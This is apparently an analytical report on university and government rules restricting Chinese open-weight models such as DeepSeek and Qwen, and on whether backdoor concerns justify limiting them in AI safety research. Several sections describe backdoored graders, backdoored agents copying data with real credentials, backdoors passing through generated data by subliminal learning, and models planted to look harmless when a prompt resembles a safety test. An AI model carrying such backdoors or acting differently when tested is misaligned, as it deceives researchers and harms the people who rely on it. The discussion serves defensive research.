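Universities elsewhere have similar exception procedures. UNSW in Sydney blocked DeepSeek's "technologies and services" in April 2025. Researchers can apply to the deputy vice-chancellor's office for an exemption (UNSW, 2025), which suggests that "technologies" includes the weights. The University of Manitoba requires people to remove DeepSeek even from personal devices that connect to its network, but the university may make exceptions for academic purposes, according to its news site, UM Today.

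An exemption procedure allows research with DeepSeek but also discourages it. A doctoral student whose experiment would work with any small open model will probably use Llama or Qwen rather than ask a deputy vice-chancellor for an exemption.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, has the strictest rule on offline copies. It generally allows open models on its shared computing cluster if they run entirely on internal storage with outbound network access disabled, but it prohibits "any use of DeepSeek (models, APIs, websites, or wrapped tools)". The centre cites surveillance and security concerns, as well as bans by other institutions and governments. Surveillance is a weak reason to ban a model on a cluster that already blocks outbound connections. Qwen appears to be allowed under the general rule, although the same concern about backdoors applies to its weights.

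Utrecht University in the Netherlands is unusual in naming Qwen, Kimi and several other Chinese products alongside DeepSeek. Its *Knowledge Security and AI* bars people from downloading such models to a university laptop "for educational purposes" and does not mention research. Some of its reasons apply to downloaded weights, such as doubts about the training data and the models' security, but others apply only to the official API or app, such as the warning that input leaves the university's infrastructure. The university also claims that the EU's AI Act does not regulate open-source models, but the Act exempts them only partly.

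| Institution | Downloaded DeepSeek weights | Downloaded Qwen or Kimi weights |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Permitted from reputable sources | Not mentioned |
| UVic | Permitted for research | Not mentioned |
| Virginia Tech | Research computing office gives guidance | Not mentioned |
| UNSW | Probably need an exemption | Not mentioned |
| Fred Hutch | Banned from the cluster | Apparently allowed if fully offline |
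| Utrecht University | Barred from university laptops for education; research not mentioned | Same as DeepSeek |

### The Department of Energy's ban on DeepSeek weights

The US Department of Energy owns national laboratories, including Argonne and Livermore, and funds university research. It sent its chief information officers a memorandum on DeepSeek on 28 March 2025. A month later, the company that runs Idaho National Laboratory passed the requirements on to all its subcontractors and to their subcontractors. Wilcox (2025) explained to them in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* that they had to report any DeepSeek product on a department device or on any device that could reach the department's network. Personal use on other devices was outside the department's authority.

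Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide* explicitly applies the ban to open weights. It calls DeepSeek a "hard stop" on Department of Energy equipment and any device with access to the department's network. The guide also has staff consider where any other model was developed, but it names no other Chinese company.

Much of the rest of the guide deals with tampered files. Staff should record the exact version, prefer safetensors, treat pickle-based files as high risk and check the extra contents of GGUF files. They should also run the model in a container that blocks outbound internet access.

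LLNL warns that a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a banned one, and tells staff to consult their security officer if a model's history is unclear. An American model trained on R1's answers could therefore need approval. Developers rarely publish their training data, so staff who follow this instruction strictly would have to ask about most open models, many more than the DeepSeek ban covers.

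The University of Idaho applied the Department of Energy's ban to its own campus in August 2025. According to *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025), the department prohibits DeepSeek, including downloadable weights, on "any equipment purchased with DOE funds". Neither the Livermore guide nor the Idaho laboratory's letter mentions equipment bought with the department's money. The difference matters for university servers that were bought with department grants but never connect to the department's network.

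The university then went further than its own account of the rule required. It blocked DeepSeek on all university-managed computers, including those unrelated to the energy research the federal rule covered, and told employees to delete any copy they had downloaded, with limited exceptions. Ewart and Nomura wrote that the restriction "ensures continued eligibility for federal research funding". Idaho had no state ban on DeepSeek at the time, according to The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025), although the state required vendors to certify that the Chinese government did not own or operate them.

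The Department of Energy has made exceptions for its own scientists. FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek* quotes Bridget Carper, one of the department's deputy chief information officers, who said the department had let two laboratories examine DeepSeek because "there's value in testing the open models". The laboratories compared it with their existing alternatives under controlled and documented conditions and found some potential benefits. Some elements could then be approved.

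NASA's rule is less explicit about downloaded weights. Its memo of 31 January 2025, which NBC DFW quotes, bans DeepSeek's "products and services" from government devices and networks and from any use with NASA's data. NASA's stated reason was that DeepSeek's servers are outside the United States. A downloaded model doesn't use those servers but could still count as a product.

### What funding rules regulate

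Research-security rules are meant to keep foreign states from exploiting or harming research. A detailed example is the set of terms that the Department of Energy attached in July 2026 to one funding call under its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) sets them out for national laboratories and their partners:

- Foreign organisations cannot take part without a waiver, and China and other countries of concern may not own or control a participant.
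- Nobody in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" may work on the project.
- Researchers must disclose their other funding and their foreign connections, and update most changes within 15 business days.
- Work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise.
- For projects that aren't open research, participants need approval before giving unpublished data to an entity under Chinese control.

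None of these terms bars researchers from running Chinese weights. The rule on talent programmes comes from a 2022 law that covers federal research agencies generally, so it also applies to National Science Foundation applicants. It concerns people's arrangements with foreign institutions, and downloading a public file does not create one.

The Genesis terms define an "AI Artifact" to include model weights that a project creates, uses or improves. This definition is for settling ownership and doesn't affect whether a team could use Qwen. A team that retrained Qwen would have to agree with its partners on rights in the new model.

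A general clause could still be used to restrict Chinese weights. It lets the department review a Genesis project for security risks at any time, then demand "project scope adjustments", withhold payment or end the agreement. Participants cannot appeal. The review is mainly about foreign influence on people and organisations, but an official who considered a Qwen-based agent a security risk could probably use the clause to have it replaced.

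Other clauses restrict only some uses of the model. Sending unpublished project data to Alibaba's API would probably break the rule on data, and might break the requirement to work in the United States. Running Qwen on an American university's server would break neither. The terms also include Congress's wish that equipment and products bought with the money be American-made "to the greatest extent practicable", but this wouldn't apply to a model downloaded for free.

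The Department of Energy has an explicit equipment ban for drones. Since 22 December 2025, grant recipients may not use its money to "procure or operate" a drone that a covered foreign entity made or assembled (Department of Energy, 2026). The ban comes from an act of Congress. A similar law on AI models would cover free downloads, because it would apply to operating a model as well as buying one.

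The Department of Energy's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, approved in December 2025, named no country or developer. It required a security assessment for open-source models inside the department, but generally exempted grant recipients and most basic and applied research. Existing security rules stayed in force, so the exemption probably did not lift the ban on DeepSeek. The exemption also did not cover research that develops AI applications for the department, such as the Genesis Mission.

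### What safety bodies and AI companies do themselves

Government testers and American AI companies use Chinese open-weight models in their own research. Testers such as CAISI have to run these models to evaluate them, so their work doesn't show that they would choose one for an unrelated experiment.

Microsoft's research on its backdoor scanner is closer to ordinary use. The researchers needed open models to modify, and one of those they used was a Qwen model. The developer's nationality was irrelevant. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic likewise worked on the crosscoder study that compared Qwen with Llama.

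Microsoft uses Qwen and also tells customers that it has not evaluated such models. The two are compatible because a researcher who plants a backdoor in a copy of Qwen takes a much smaller risk than a customer who builds a product on it.

### Avoidance without a published rule

The clearest sign of avoidance comes from ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, which runs open models on its own hardware for scientists. An earlier version of its service page listed five Qwen chat models and one Qwen model for analysing images. That version also listed OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, so Qwen was still available then or later.

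By 3 December 2025, all six models were gone from the list that Tanikanti, Uram and colleagues (2025) presented to users in *Deploying AI Inference Services at ALCF*. ALCF's inference service had about 220 users and had generated more than 11 billion tokens. In 2026, ALCF added new models from Google, Nvidia and Mistral, but none from Qwen or DeepSeek.

Argonne gave no reason for the change, but a decision to avoid Chinese models seems more likely than routine housekeeping. The centre removed every Qwen model, including two Qwen3 models less than a year old. It also dropped two older Llama models and a small Mistral chat model, which housekeeping could explain, but it kept other models from both of those families. The decision to avoid Chinese models may not have been informal, because the department could have given an instruction that it did not publish.

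Official advice can also discourage use without forbidding it. The University of Wollongong in Australia blocks DeepSeek on campus networks and does not officially endorse it for research, according to its guidance *Are you using DeepSeek AI*. A cautious researcher might therefore avoid the weights too, although the guidance's data warnings are about DeepSeek's hosted services.

Some developers of Western models expected to benefit from this caution. In May 2025 Nathan Lambert, who had an interest in the outcome because he works on the American open model OLMo, saw distrust of Chinese models as a "big opportunity" for Western laboratories. He also warned that the restrictive licences on Llama and Gemma could lead IT departments to reject those models. Willison (2025), a programmer commenting on Lambert's post, attributed the distrust of Chinese models to secret training data.

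It is therefore hard to tell why researchers changed models unless they explain it. They may have wanted a better licence, a newer model or one that suited their computers. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a project to produce open-weight models for science, which could draw even researchers with no security concerns away from Qwen.

People who modify open models show little sign of generally moving away from Chinese ones, which were the basis for most new derivatives on Hugging Face in early 2026. But those derivatives include work by hobbyists, companies and developers in China, so they could easily hide a shift among Western laboratories. A survey of which models research groups have rejected, and why, would be much better evidence.

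## Do the concerns justify limiting use in safety research?

Whether researchers should avoid Chinese weights depends on how they use them. Studying a small Qwen model on an offline machine carries little risk, and banning that would do more harm than good. Limits are easier to justify when a model has access to real passwords or when a team publishes a version for others to deploy, though most of the precautions would make sense for an American model too. Even when there is nothing to steal, a quirk in one model, whether planted or accidental, can mislead researchers.

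### How much research a limit would affect

Nobody appears to have counted how much AI safety research uses Chinese models. The closest figures are from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 from 2023 to mid-2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Of the 2026 papers that used several model families, 62.1% used Qwen, almost as many as used OpenAI's GPT models. Of the papers that used only one family, 22.0% used Qwen. Safety researchers often compare models, so the share of their papers that use Qwen is probably closer to the higher figure.

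Those totals include papers from China. Among single-family papers with no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% used a Chinese open model in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2023. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out papers whose authors' countries are unknown, including about 60% of the 2026 Qwen papers. WIRED separately examined more than 5,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference and found Qwen in more than 60 by American authors, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

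### Studying a small model on an isolated machine

Suppose a researcher runs text through a small Qwen model on a machine with no network connection and records the model's activations. The text could contain a backdoor trigger, especially if it came from the public web. But the model has no tools, so a backdoor could only change the activations and the output. That might spoil the experiment, but it couldn't leak data. It takes a few minutes to use the official safetensors file, avoid running bundled code and leave the network off.

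A ban would seriously hamper safety research because closed models are a poor substitute. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed 258 papers that needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models. The researchers who used closed models did almost nothing with them except send prompts.

A team that gave up Qwen would therefore need another open model and would lose tools built for Qwen. For example, it would generally have to retrain a sparse autoencoder on the new model's activations.

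### Grading answers and generating data

Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. A backdoored grader could give good marks to any answer containing a secret phrase, and someone who wanted a dangerous model to pass could train it to include the phrase. Trained-in bias is a more likely problem. If *r* is the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of those that the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

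measured rate = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*

Suppose 20% of a model's answers on each subject are harmful, and the grader never flags a harmless one. If the grader flags 90% of harmful answers on most subjects but only 60% on Chinese politics, the measured rates of harmful answers are 18% and 12%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model behaves better on Chinese politics.

A simple safeguard is to have people and a model from another developer grade a sample of the same answers. Dunivin compared labels from DeepSeek's V4 Flash with 150 made by hand before using the model to label passages from papers. This is a reasonable check for general bias, but it would probably miss a rare trigger. Even if all 150 labels matched, a fault could still affect up to about 2% of all passages.

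Banning Chinese models as graders would do little harm to safety research, because grading doesn't require access to weights and many Western models can do it. The main exception is material that the providers of closed models block, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. Generating large training sets would be more expensive without the cheaper Chinese models.

### Giving an agent a command line and credentials

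A backdoored agent with real credentials on a laboratory network could copy unpublished work or alter another team's data. A date might trigger the backdoor, or a phrase in a code repository that the agent reads. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, and an attacker who hijacked an agent without a backdoor could do the same damage.

A laboratory can run the agent on a disposable machine, limit it to a few network addresses, and give it credentials that expire within hours and open only one folder. If the agent is only helping to write code, a ban on Chinese models would do little harm, since American agents do the job at least as well. If the team is studying the agent itself, the team may need open weights to retrain it, but can give it fake credentials.

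A rule against giving Chinese models real credentials is therefore the easiest limit to justify. The rule would be better if it covered every model, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

### Publishing a model that others will deploy

If a team retrains Qwen to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and uploads the result, a hospital could build an assistant on it. A backdoor in Qwen could survive the retraining, and the hospital would not have the protection of the team's isolated machine. Something in the hospital's ordinary work that the team never tested could trigger the backdoor.

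The team can name the exact base checkpoint, scan it and state whether the model is fit for anything beyond research. It can also publish its training data and code, so that someone who distrusts Qwen can repeat the work on another base model. Publishing them is probably the most useful precaution, and it takes almost no extra work if the team planned for it.

A ban on Chinese models would separate safety research from the models most developers use. Most new derivatives are built on Qwen, by Lambert and Brand's count, so a safety method demonstrated only on Llama might not work for most of the people who could adopt it. A ban would also stop researchers from sharing deliberately backdoored copies of Qwen, which other groups need for testing detectors. But a team that expects hospitals to deploy its model has a good reason to choose a base model whose supplier the hospitals can hold responsible.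 Choosing one at the start of a project is much easier than switching later.

### Whether traits pass through generated data

A model that writes training data may pass on traits that the data does not seem to contain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" copy of the model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

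A simplified calculation shows why it helps if both models start from the same weights. Let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

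Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

This is never negative, so copying the teacher's numbers tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and the student can pick up the love of owls too. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Backdoors can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a copy of the original model on 90,000 number sequences generated by the backdoored one. The copy answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The sequences contained neither names nor French, so searching them for suspicious words would have found nothing.

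However, that student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. A second version that used only text needed 4.5 million sequences.

Switching to another model family reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained small Pythia and OLMo student models on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured a particular animal. The paper counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

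| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Numbers are also an unusually narrow kind of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher model answers a broad range of questions, which is closer to how laboratories generate data.

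CTGT's July 2026 test is consistent with this, since DeepSeek's censorship did not pass to an American model. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains that CTGT distilled DeepSeek into OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B using only finance data. DeepSeek's answers on Chinese political subjects differed from its answers on matched foreign ones by about 45 points on a 100-point scale. The distilled models stayed within one point of the models they started from.

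This is reassuring for a bank that uses DeepSeek to write finance exercises for an American model, but it is much weaker evidence for a laboratory that uses a Chinese model to write general conversations. According to a commenter who quoted CTGT's write-up, each stage used fewer than 200 training examples, while the experiments where traits did pass used tens of thousands. CTGT had also not yet tested a student descended from a Chinese model, where transfer is more likely. If the data includes political answers, the student can learn bias directly from what they say, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum found when they trained Llama on answers from DeepSeek's website.

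A sensible rule for safety work is to avoid using a distrusted model to generate training data for another model from the same base, unless the study is about how traits transfer between models.

### When the model distorts the finding

Research on subliminal learning also offers a real example of a result that depends on the choice of model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and takes less computing power. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when they retrained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

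Even Qwen's default system prompt, which says that Alibaba Cloud created the model, affected the results of one experiment. Nief and colleagues used that prompt while training a Qwen student model to acquire a preference for wolves. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt and 12.9% without it. A researcher who always kept the default could have mistaken an effect that depended largely on the prompt for a general one.

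None of this shows any sign of sabotage, but a planted behaviour could mislead people in the same way. If a model had learned to look harmless whenever a prompt resembled a well-known safety test, researchers might credit their new safeguard with an improvement it didn't cause, even if they ran the model offline.

Repeating the main experiment on a model of different origin is a good way to test whether a result comes from something planted in the model. If the result appears in both Qwen and OLMo, something planted in Qwen cannot be the whole explanation. If it appears only in Qwen, the cause could be size, training data or many other things, so a failed replication is not evidence of a backdoor. With small models, the second experiment can often run on the same machine.

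An American model is an imperfect comparison, however. Fortune (2026) describes an Oversight Board study of ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. A censorship effect that appears in both Qwen and Llama might therefore come from text that both were trained on.

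Western developers also train on data generated by Chinese models, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives Thinking Machines' Inkling as an example. So the best second model is one with a well-documented history.

### Whether Western weights could replace them

The concerns could justify limiting use in many new projects, because researchers have alternatives. In Miller and colleagues' sample, which ended in 2024, only 17 of the 258 papers that needed weights came from searches for Qwen models, so researchers doing this kind of work largely did without Qwen until recently. Among newer large models, Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of their size.

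Small models, which many safety researchers rely on, are harder to replace. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Gemma and Llama come in similar sizes, but a team using them would have fewer earlier results to compare with its own. No Western model can replace Qwen in a study of Qwen itself.

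### The argument over a general limit

One argument for a general limit is that use-specific rules work only if researchers notice when a use changes. A student might start with an offline Qwen model and later give the same checkpoint access to a command line because the scripts already work. Habit influences these choices. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which presents a method for blocking hidden traits, tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B because this "follows the existing literature". A ban would be simpler to follow, but a laboratory could get most of the same protection by requiring approval before any model receives credentials, and that rule would also cover agents built on American models.

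Reputation is another concern. If someone found a backdoor in Qwen, critics could question years of safety results. Semafor reports that Cursor has already faced criticism for building on Kimi. In Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Lambert accepts that it can make sense for large organisations to avoid these models when they cannot fully remove a risk and expect it to grow.

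Researchers are in a better position than Cursor because they normally name the models they use in their papers. Results that also hold on a Western model would still be credible if someone discovered a backdoor in Qwen.

The most serious argument for limiting use is that safety research is an attractive target. A state might want to make Western monitoring methods fail, or to steal secrets from laboratories that test unreleased models. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep untrusted agents off those laboratories' networks. Sabotaging the research would require a developer to anticipate the experiments. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, so it is very unlikely that anyone designed the model to mislead research on that effect. A developer could still train a model to do something more general, such as behave well whenever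 a prompt looks like a test.

Opponents of a general limit reply that it would break comparisons with earlier work and reduce scrutiny of the models that most people build on. The break in comparisons is mostly temporary, since a team can run one study on both the old and new models and then switch.

The loss of scrutiny would last longer. Supporters could exempt security audits, as some of the bills in Congress do, but people also learn about models while studying something else. Nief and colleagues were not auditing Qwen when they found that its default instruction could switch on a learned behaviour. An exemption for audits alone would probably not have covered their work.

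### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Researchers could investigate some of the disputed facts. CTGT could run its planned test on a student model descended from a Chinese model. Others could test whether well-known Qwen findings hold for Western models, or publish scans of the official checkpoints that safety researchers use most.

Better evidence would not end the dispute, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to act on an uncertain probability. By the earlier rule, switching models makes sense when *p* × *L*, the extra probability of sabotage times the loss, is greater than the cost. Suppose two researchers agree that *p* is somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, and that switching would cost $5,000. (All the figures here are invented.)

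For an agent whose credentials could expose $10 million of work, switching is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.05%. That threshold is within their range, so a researcher who plans for the worst case would switch, while one who thinks the low end is more likely might not. For an offline experiment worth $20,000, switching is worthwhile only if *p* is above 25%, so both researchers should keep using Qwen.

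The offline case changes if a false result could lead AI companies to rely on a useless safeguard, because *L* would then be far larger. But switching to Llama would only replace Qwen's possible quirks with Llama's. Running the experiment on both models would cost about as much as switching and would give some protection against the quirks of either.
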